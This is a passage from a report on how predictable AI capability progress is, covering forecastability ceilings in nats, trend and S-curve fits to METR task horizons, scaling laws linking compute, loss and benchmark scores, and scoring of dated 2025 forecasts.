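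The third answer is that the probabilities are the forecaster's own beliefs. This works for one-off events, and the ceiling is then the improvement the forecaster expects from the data. But two people with different beliefs will calculate different ceilings from the same data, and either may gain less than they expected. The forecaster who still trusts the signal at 80% expects to gain 0.193 nats per question but loses 0.085.

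In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon propose a notation that labels every expectation with the quantity to predict, the information available, and the date of the probability distribution used for the averaging. Textbook proofs that the best forecast is right on average usually omit the date. A forecaster today can average only over today's distribution. If its mean shifts before the outcome arrives, the forecast will be biased even if the forecaster used all the available information perfectly.

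For AI, the most practical approach is to interpret probabilities as beliefs and check them against reference classes. The ceilings in the trend example reflect beliefs, because they depend on an assumed prior and shock size. They are only as good as their assumptions, and the one most likely to fail is that growth is fixed.

### A growth rate that wanders

We can relax this assumption by letting the growth rate follow its own random walk. Each quarter it changes by a random amount with a variance of 0.05K², where K is still the standard deviation of the quarterly shocks to the level. Over five years, the total change in the growth rate has a standard deviation of K, as large as the original uncertainty about growth.

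A change in growth next quarter affects every later quarter, so it enters an h-quarter forecast h times. The following quarter's change enters h − 1 times, and so on. Adding the squares gives an extra variance of

w = 0.05K² × h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6

Nobody can predict these changes, so w applies equally to the baseline forecaster and to the one with eight quarters of data. Keep their uncertainty about *current* growth as before, with variances of K² and K²/9. The ceiling is then

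F(h) = ½ ln[(h + h² + w/K²) / (h + h²/9 + w/K²)]

| Forecast horizon | Ceiling with fixed growth (nats) | Ceiling with wandering growth (nats) | Standard deviation of the best forecast, fixed growth | Standard deviation of the best forecast, wandering growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1.05K | 1.08K |
| 4 quarters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 2.40K | 2.70K |
| 20 quarters | 0.94 | 0.50 | 8.03K | 14.4K |
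| 40 quarters | 1.01 | 0.36 | 14.8K | 36.4K |
| 80 quarters | 1.05 | 0.23 | 28.1K | 97.4K |

The two columns of ceilings are almost equal one quarter ahead but differ more than fourfold twenty years ahead. The ceiling keeps rising toward 1.10 nats with fixed growth, but with wandering growth it peaks at about 0.59 nats two years ahead and then falls toward zero. It falls because w grows with the cube of the horizon and eventually outweighs what the data show about current growth.

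When K is 0.24 for the logarithm of the task horizon, the five-year forecast range that contains the outcome two-thirds of the time widens from a factor of 7 on either side of the median to a factor of about 32.

These ceilings are still slightly too high. If growth also wandered in the past, older data would be less informative about current growth, and eight quarters of data would leave a variance of about 0.21K² instead of K²/9 (0.11K²). Even an infinitely long record would not reduce it below 0.20K². With a variance of 0.21K², the four-quarter ceiling falls from 0.54 to 0.44 nats, but the shape of the profile stays the same.

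A short record gives little evidence about which profile is right. Suppose growth does wander, and a forecaster starts with even odds between the two models. Eight quarters of data provide, on average, only 0.04 nats of evidence for the correct model, which moves the odds to about 51 to 49. Sixteen quarters provide 0.32 nats. Forty quarters provide 3.9 nats, or odds of nearly 50 to 1, but no public measure of AI capability covers ten years. The long-range ceiling therefore depends mostly on how stable the forecaster assumes growth to be.

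### Has AI progress already changed speed?

A large, sudden break should be easier to detect than gradual change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a break in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code under tight limits.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all others. The rest allowed a single breakpoint or various kinds of acceleration, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

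The researchers compared the curves by imitating real forecasting. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main score was the error over the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two-line model did best overall on these three, and it showed reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving roughly two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't concentrated on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected.

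The result is good evidence that growth in these measures hasn't been constant since 2023, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change. The researchers chose their curves in 2026, and a forecaster in early 2024 could hardly have included a separate line for reasoning models, since OpenAI didn't release the first one, o1-preview, until that September. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which helps train the models.

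Fithian found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so if models' underlying ability grew steadily, their task horizons would rise quickly through that range and then more slowly. The best models passed through it in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration may be an artifact of measuring difficulty in human time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger human testers for the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time. But neither problem explains why the ECI accelerated, as it doesn't use human completion times.

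Several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two-line model, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Curves that are hard to distinguish over six months can differ widely over five years. Suppose two curves start from the same task horizon, and the natural logarithm of that horizon is currently growing by 1.93 a year on both. On one curve that rate stays constant, and on the other it rises by 0.193 every year. Their forecasts differ by 2.4% after six months and by a factor of 11 after five years.

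Even a straight-line forecast depends on the trend's starting date, and choosing that date amounts to deciding when the last break happened. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon of 320 minutes, these rates imply horizons of about 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later.

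If each of the eight curves comes with a full probability distribution, a forecaster can combine them instead of choosing one, starting with equal weights and using Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the curves that predict well. The mixture gives the outcomes at least an eighth of the probability that the best curve gave them, so its total log loss over the whole run of forecasts exceeds the best curve's by at most ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The added loss is small, but the guarantee doesn't extend to curves left off the list.

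### The case for S-shaped growth

Growth might also slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the task horizons of 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025.

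Nobody disputes that growth has limits, but it is hard to find the limit in advance. The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the observation that growth has limits "technically true" and mocks the habit of answering every AI forecast with it. On a logistic curve, the growth rate of a quantity h is r(1 − h/M), where r is the initial rate and M is the maximum. At a task horizon of 5 hours, a limit of 100 hours would have slowed growth by only 5%, and a limit of 10,000 hours by 0.05%. METR's data are too noisy to distinguish these cases, although the first curve is about to flatten and the second has eleven doublings left.

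Ge and colleagues' curve had a much lower limit, so later data could test it quickly. A logistic curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve must level off at around 200 minutes.

The forecast failed almost immediately. By the time the preprint appeared in February 2026, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon at 289 minutes on the old task suite, though the confidence interval included 200 minutes. The later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra gives the lower end of its interval as 5.3 hours. METR's change of task suite raised some estimates, but by far too little to explain the difference from the forecast.

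The curve had looked good because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they compared the two in minutes. They had fitted their own curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in logarithms. They also calculated both scores on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They gave the 2026 ICML version a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

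Their second model is more interesting. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the abilities of the base model and one for the contribution of reasoning:

task horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data. As the first technology levels off, the second drives growth, and the product can look exponential until the last technology levels off too. The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024 for the base model and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The fitted curve stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 3, 2026, then flattens unless a new breakthrough arrives.

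This forecast has also done badly. Extending METR's 196-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025 gives a task horizon of only five or six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached about twice that in February 2026. The old exponential was too low as well, and the S-curve would fall further below it over time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on longer tasks, and Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

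The failure of these two curves doesn't rule out a later plateau. It remains plausible that exponential growth comes from a succession of separate technologies, in which case the long-run trend depends on breakthroughs that can't be predicted from past task horizons. Ge and colleagues conclude that only people with knowledge of the field can judge whether another breakthrough is coming. The evidence for that judgment would have to come from this report's wide public set, because the narrow set doesn't contain it.

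### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon distinguish three reasons why a forecast can fail. An Oxford Martin School article that Hendry co-wrote illustrates them with dice.

*Intrinsic* unpredictability is chance with known odds. A fair die lands on six three times in a row once in 216 attempts on average, and studying earlier rolls doesn't help predict when. In Hendry and Mizon's definition, knowing the data doesn't change the variable's distribution, so the mutual information between the variable and the data is zero.

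*Instance* unpredictability is the occasional extreme result from a distribution that hasn't changed. The chance of rolling ten sixes in a row with a fair die is about one in 60 million, but someone will probably do it if enough people play. Forecasters can allow for such events with heavy-tailed distributions, although they can't know when the next one will happen or how large it will be.

*Extrinsic* unpredictability comes from an unexpected change in the distribution itself, as when someone puts a magnet in a die and the calculated odds no longer apply. For example, economic growth per person rose from a fraction of a percent a year before the Industrial Revolution to around 2% in rich countries today, an increase that luck under the old distribution could not plausibly explain.

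Forecasters can't tell from one surprising observation whether it is an extreme result or a break, but they usually can after the next few. If outcomes are independent and the distribution hasn't changed, the chance of landing at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, whatever the distribution's shape, and the chance of doing so twice in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. After a break, surprises come in clusters. In a random walk like the one in the trend example, a large shock permanently shifts the level, so forecasters should look for clusters in the growth rates.

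Hendry and Mizon recommend forecasts that recover quickly after a break, even if they lose some accuracy in normal times. They tested one on Japanese exports, which fell by about half in the year after the 2008 financial crisis. They describe the fall as more than 70%, but that is a change in logarithms. A standard model fitted to data up to June 2008 kept predicting a return toward normal, so its forecasts were too high throughout the fall. The robust alternative took the latest figure and added 95% of its latest change. Its typical error from July 2008 to June 2011 was 0.098, against 0.124 for the standard model. On the calmer data before the crisis, its typical error had been nearly twice the standard model's.

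The equivalent for AI is to give recent growth more weight than the long-run average. Cotra's January 2026 forecast did this to a small extent. A forecaster who gives recent growth even more weight will detect a real acceleration sooner but will also react more to measurement errors, which are unusually large for the newest models.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A break can come from inside the process. Hendry and Mizon mention George Soros's idea of reflexivity, in which investors' changing views alter the market they are trying to predict. AI has a more direct feedback loop, because AI systems now help build their successors.

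Some of Epoch AI's curves correspond to different strengths of feedback. Let y be a measure of capability that would rise in a straight line without feedback. If the speed of progress is proportional to how far y has risen above some starting level a, then y grows exponentially. If the speed is proportional to the square of that distance, y follows the hyperbola y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at time t₀. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but a modest change in the strength of feedback can still greatly change the long-range forecast.

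Even if the rule behind the feedback is constant, old data would provide very little evidence about it, because the effect was tiny when AI contributed little to research. In the trend example, suppose average growth is K per quarter and AI assistance raises it by 1%. A forecaster who knew the original growth rate exactly would get only 0.0004 nats of evidence of the change from eight quarters of data. If AI assistance doubled growth, each quarter would provide 0.5 nats. Forecasters may therefore get clear evidence of feedback only once it is already strong.

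AI may now be speeding up AI progress substantially in places. Newsroom America reports that, by METR's assessment, AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If the whole field sped up that much from METR's 131-day doubling time, the task horizon would grow about 48-fold in a year instead of sevenfold. But the assessment covers only one company, and some recent measurements already include part of the speed-up. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026.

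The loop could be weaker than these figures suggest. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where success is quick to verify, as in coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. If such choices become the bottleneck, faster coding will have less and less effect.

### Estimating the ceiling from a short record

A forecaster might hope to avoid these modelling choices by estimating mutual information directly from a series. The usual method starts by plotting each pair of values, one from the forecast date and one from h steps later, as a point on a graph. For each of the N points, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and counts how many points are within that distance horizontally (n₁) and vertically (n₂). The estimate is approximately the average of

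ln[kN / (n₁n₂)]

With 200 points and k = 5, unrelated present and future values would give counts of about 32 in each direction and an estimate near zero. If present and future are closely related, the nearest neighbours are closer and the counts are smaller. Counts of 16 would give an estimate of about 1.4 nats.

Catt's guideline of at least 200 observations, which would require 50 years of quarterly data or nearly 17 years of monthly data, may be too strict. In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) tested the method on simulated series with known correct answers. The average error was 0.027 nats for series of 240 observations and rose only to 0.065 nats with 30 pairs. For AI, however, an error of 0.065 nats is nearly as large as the 0.08-nat difference between fixed and wandering growth at four quarters.

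Catt also applied the method to 47,992 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and found that higher estimates were only weakly associated with better forecasts. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.11 for a standard statistical method and 0.13 for a neural network, so the estimates explained between 1% and 2% of the variation in ranks. Catt's earlier summary of companion work had reported correlations of 0.41 to 0.72 in magnitude for most types of series, but those correlations used percentage errors, which tend to be small for any series whose level is high compared with its variation.

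The correlations are weak partly because each estimate is compared with the error of a single forecast, which is noisy. The pattern is clearer across many series. The median error in the tenth of series with the highest estimates was 29% lower than in the bottom tenth for the statistical method and 37% lower for the neural network. The estimates also used only one past value, while the forecasting methods used many. The estimates are therefore more useful for sorting thousands of series than for judging one, and AI forecasters have only a handful of series.

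Many of the M4 series had trends, which Catt deliberately left in. For such a series, the method measures how strongly past and future values moved together in the observed data, not the mutual information of a stable process. A steadily rising series gets a high estimate just because later values are higher. The record ECI would also get a high estimate, which would mostly reflect the fact that AI has been improving.

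Collecting the data more often wouldn't help much, because the record changes only with major releases. Catt warns that a reliable estimate after a regime change may need a lot of data from the new regime. If the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was such a change, AI forecasters had about nine quarters of relevant data by the end of 2026.

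## How much compute and scaling laws say about capability

Forecasting AI progress requires predicting how much compute developers will have and what they will achieve with it. This section covers only the second problem, how well someone could predict what a model can do if they knew exactly how much compute it would use.

Scaling laws link compute to capability in three steps. Compute predicts pretraining loss, loss predicts benchmark scores, and scores indicate useful ability. Each step loses some information. If the four quantities formed a jointly normal Markov chain, the R² values of the steps would multiply, so three steps with an R² of 0.8 each would leave an R² of 0.51 between compute and useful ability. Mutual information would fall from 0.80 nats for a single step to 0.36 nats for the whole chain.

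### From compute to loss

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common formula for loss:

L(C) = c/C^γ + h

C is training compute, and h is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers estimate h, c and γ from smaller training runs. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, therefore took about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

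The formula works best when a developer keeps the architecture, training data and test text the same and changes only the scale. The constants then stay the same, so the developer can fit the curve to small runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one. Loss also has little random noise because it is an average over many tokens. If the losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million tokens would have a standard error of 0.002.

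Companies use different training recipes, so the constants in one company's scaling law may not apply to another's models. Because companies also measure loss differently, only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, as Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

The way a model splits text into tokens can by itself change its loss per token. If two models give the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 90 nats, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 90, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that even OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

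### From loss to benchmark scores

Scores usually follow an S-curve, in which the log odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log odds, a score of 5% rises to 28%, then to 74%, then to 96%. A forecaster who has seen only models that score near 5% must estimate that slope from very small differences in score.

Loss can replace compute in this formula, and it often works better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

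When conditions vary more, the relationship is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

The choice of text used to measure loss could also change a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on two different datasets had the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when loss was measured on web text, but that one dataset looked much better than the other when it was measured on computer code.

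The 39% figure probably understates how often loss is informative. A score that falls steadily is as predictable as one that rises steadily. A sudden jump is also predictable if you know where it happens, but someone who has seen only models below the jump doesn't. Other tasks seem to have no trend only because the models tested are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, in one group of models, but a clearer one in a group with a wider range of losses.

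Two models can have the same loss on a multiple-choice question but different scores. Suppose both give the correct answer a probability of 30%, so their loss on it is the same. The first gives the three wrong answers 25%, 25% and 20%, so it picks the correct one. The second gives them 40%, 20% and 10%, so it picks a wrong one.

Averaging the loss discards information too. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has the same average loss, 0.693, as one that gives half of them 100% and the other half 25%, although the two may have quite different abilities. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict task scores for the rest of a training run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities of individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve given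 the true average loss.

Most of that improvement seems to come from the early scores. On the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately, the S-curve's average error was 3.6 points. A version of the network without loss data reduced it to 2.1, and adding token probabilities reduced it only to 1.8. They also found that the S-curve's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones, which matters more for forecasting across companies.

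### Predicting scores across companies

Outsiders rarely know a model's loss, so they have tried to predict benchmark scores directly from compute. In 2024, Owen fitted curves to published models from different developers and found that aggregate scores were fairly predictable but scores on individual tasks were much less so. One reason is that errors on separate tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by about 15 points, independently of one another, the forecast of the average score will be off by only about 3 points.

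The same year, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for a few shared factors behind them. A family here means models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2. One general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Adding a factor for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%.

Within each model family, the general factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how efficiently they converted compute into capability.

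To test their method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The test included four tasks known for sudden jumps in performance. The shared factors predicted the jumps well, while predictions from compute alone were much less accurate. They also published their formulas in advance and tested them on 20 newer models, where the predictions held up well.

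This is strong evidence that a model's scores on some benchmarks help predict its scores on others, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast how a future model will score. Calculating a new model's factors requires testing it on the other benchmarks first. A forecaster who knows only the model's planned compute has to use the relationship between compute and capability, which works well only within a model family.

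An R² of 0.9 equals 1.15 nats of mutual information under the usual conversion for jointly normal data. That figure is very rough, partly because the data aren't normal. A family of three models has only three values of compute, which can provide at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of information about any other variable.

The R² also measures how well a line fits the points used to draw it. With three models, unrelated, normally distributed values would give an R² above 0.9 about 20% of the time, and with four, about 5%. The pattern is too consistent across families to be chance, but its strength in any one family is uncertain.

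The choice of models also affects R². Developers tend to publish the models that worked, and they often choose widely spaced sizes. An R² of 0.9 means that compute accounts for nine times as much variance as everything else. Among models whose log compute has only a third of the standard deviation, the same line with the same scatter would have an R² of 0.5, or 0.35 nats. The leading models at any time may well be this similar in compute, so knowing their compute would help little in predicting which one is best.

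Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. The factor captures whatever varies most among the models, which is mostly size when the collection runs from tiny models to huge ones. A strong correlation between the factor and compute is therefore not very surprising.

A larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker relationship. It linked about 40% of the variance in scores among more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard to model size, and about 9% to who had submitted the model. If the 40% were an R² for jointly normal data, size would provide about 0.26 nats of information about a model's score. However, size here means the number of parameters, which is only one component of compute. Many of the models were also modified copies of the same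 few originals, so they provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

Hardy and colleagues also measured how much the benefit of size varies with the setting (the benchmark, architecture, contributor and tuning method). They treat the benefit in each setting as a slope, and define reliability as the square of the average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. A reliability of 1 would mean that size helps equally in every setting. Reliability was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor behind them. If the slopes are normally distributed, the raw-score figure implies that larger models would do worse in about one setting in seven. Like Owen's result, this suggests that compute is a better guide to overall capability than to any particular skill.

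### The best score at a given compute

Someone who wants to forecast a record needs to know how well the best models do, not the average one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute:

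score = y₀ + Lσ(a + b log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is how far the curve rises above y₀, σ is the logistic function, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in MATH (a mathematics benchmark), and 42% on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test can't detect a curve that is too high, because even a curve above every model would be only two points off. But a second measure, which does penalise such curves, was also stable.

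Compute improved these forecasts less than one might expect. For later models, the S-curve scored 21% lower on that second measure (lower is better) than a constant that ignored compute. Most of the periods were only three months long, and this comparison covered only levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached, so it provides little evidence about a much larger model several years from now.

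The curve for mathematics kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data cover. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the increase may come from extra compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on many more tokens. But the mathematics curve also rose at a given level of compute, mainly at the high end.

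Much of the gain in benchmark scores at a given level of compute comes after pretraining. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the best scores for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below the best on mathematics and instruction-following.

### GPT-4o and o3: the same loss, different capabilities

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how large this effect can be. In December 2026, Kaplan compared the pretraining losses that OpenAI had published with capability scores from Anthropic. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

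| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from an internal Anthropic index, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The index seems close to the public ECI, on which Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06.

GPT-4o and o3 differ in loss by only 0.002. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, so that difference is about a month of progress. The two models differ in capability by 22 ECI points, or about a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for leading reasoning models.

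*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported another tenfold increase in both the compute for this stage of training and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect either change. It is measured before reinforcement learning, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

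The comparison is uncontrolled, so it can't show exactly how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But other models fit the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

Among the four OpenAI models in the table, loss and capability are almost uncorrelated. But Kaplan chose these models to illustrate the weakness of loss as a measure, so they don't show how well loss predicts capability in general. He also calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

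But these examples are enough to show that loss is not a sufficient statistic for capability, because other facts about a model's training can improve the forecast. Suppose half of all models with a loss near 0.90 were like GPT-4o and half were like o3. Learning which kind a model was would add ln 2, or about 0.693, nats of information that its loss doesn't contain.

Total compute isn't enough to predict a model's capability either. Model families differ in how efficiently they use compute, and mathematics scores at a given level of compute have risen. Two developers with the same total could also divide it differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 doesn't prove the point by itself, because reinforcement learning added to o3's total compute.

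Outsiders who infer a model's training compute from its capabilities can make large errors for the same reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

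### From scores to useful ability

The last step is the hardest to measure, because useful ability has no agreed scale. Kearns points out that people care whether a model can do mathematics, not whether it does well on a particular benchmark. A benchmark score can overstate that ability if the model saw the questions during training, or if the score drops when someone rewords a problem or changes the names in it.

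Even an accurate score can rank models wrongly for practical work, because human maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass automatic tests. Suppose one model passes 60% of the tests and another 70%, but maintainers would accept 55% of the first model's passing changes and 45% of the second's. The lower-scoring model would then produce usable code on more tasks, 33% compared with 31.5%.

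Predicting useful abilities directly from loss is harder still. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, but it published this after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody will be able to score this forecast because it doesn't specify which capabilities.

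## What dated forecasts of AI progress have shown

Many forecasts of AI progress name a specific quantity and a date, and some of those dates have now passed.

### What a track record can prove

A forecaster's expected gain over the baseline cannot exceed the mutual information, so a good record gives a lower bound on it. Suppose a forecaster gains an average of 0.15 nats on 100 independent questions, and the gains have a standard deviation of 0.55 nats, as they do for the 80% signal. The standard error is then 0.055 nats, and we can be 95% confident that the average mutual information for such questions is at least 0.06 nats.

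Forecasters can do poorly even when better forecasts are possible. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, did significantly better than chance but worse than the site's average for all questions. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the forecasters may have understood it less well, and the scores alone don't show which.

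Comparing forecasters with each other is more informative. If one reliably beats another by 0.10 nats per question using the same information, the weaker forecaster's approximation error is at least 0.10 nats, because the stronger one's can't be below zero. Both may still be far below the best score that information allows.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict eleven AI outcomes for the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

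| Target | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 = human expert reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
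| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

For the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey's median forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 12 points. Predicting no change from the scores known after o3's announcement would have given an error of 35 points. If both forecasts had been bell curves with spreads equal to those errors, the survey medians would have scored about 1.0 nat per question better than the no-change forecast. That figure is generous to the survey because it uses spreads set in hindsight and a no-change baseline, when almost everyone expected scores to rise.

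The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record on that benchmark from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) shows that the later forecasts were generally more bullish. The 40% median therefore mixes forecasts made before o3's result was public with more bullish ones made after.

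Some of the errors came from poor use of public data. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible average. On Cybench, some forecasters stressed how hard the tasks were but didn't extrapolate the trend. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability, but Anthropic published the winning result, 32 of 39 tasks.

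Forecasters expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 71.7% to 88%, but it reached only 80.9%. The log odds of success rose by 0.51, about half the 1.06 that the forecast implied. Forecasters had argued that developers were training hard for this test and that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were basically right and that the shortfall may have been due to chance.

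AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average log loss was 0.715 nats, slightly worse than the 0.693 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but this result also doesn't establish a lower bound on how much of AI progress can be forecast.

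### Scoring the revenue miss

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The published median can't be scored by log loss without a spread, so let us compare two illustrative forecasts. Both use a bell curve for the natural logarithm of revenue, centred on $16 billion, but one has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other 0.8. The loss is

loss = ln(s√(2π)) + d²/(2s²)

where s is the standard deviation and d is the error on the log scale, here ln(30.4/16) = 0.642. The narrow forecast has a loss of 1.29 nats and the wide one 1.02, so admitting more uncertainty would have scored better by 0.27 nats.

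The wide forecast scores better only if revenue is below about $9.3 billion or above $27.6 billion.

An outdated starting figure caused about half of the miss. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the December total for the three companies at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give $21.8 billion from the later figure. The narrow forecast would then have beaten the wide one, with a loss of 0.35 nats compared with 0.78.

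The rest of the miss was real surprise, since revenue grew almost fivefold and Cotra, who placed third in the survey, had predicted only about $17 billion. For December 2026, Cotra gave a median of $110 billion, a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. On a log scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.7 below the median and 1.2 above it, so Cotra's actual uncertainty about revenue was at least close to that of the wide example.

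### Trend models on the same targets

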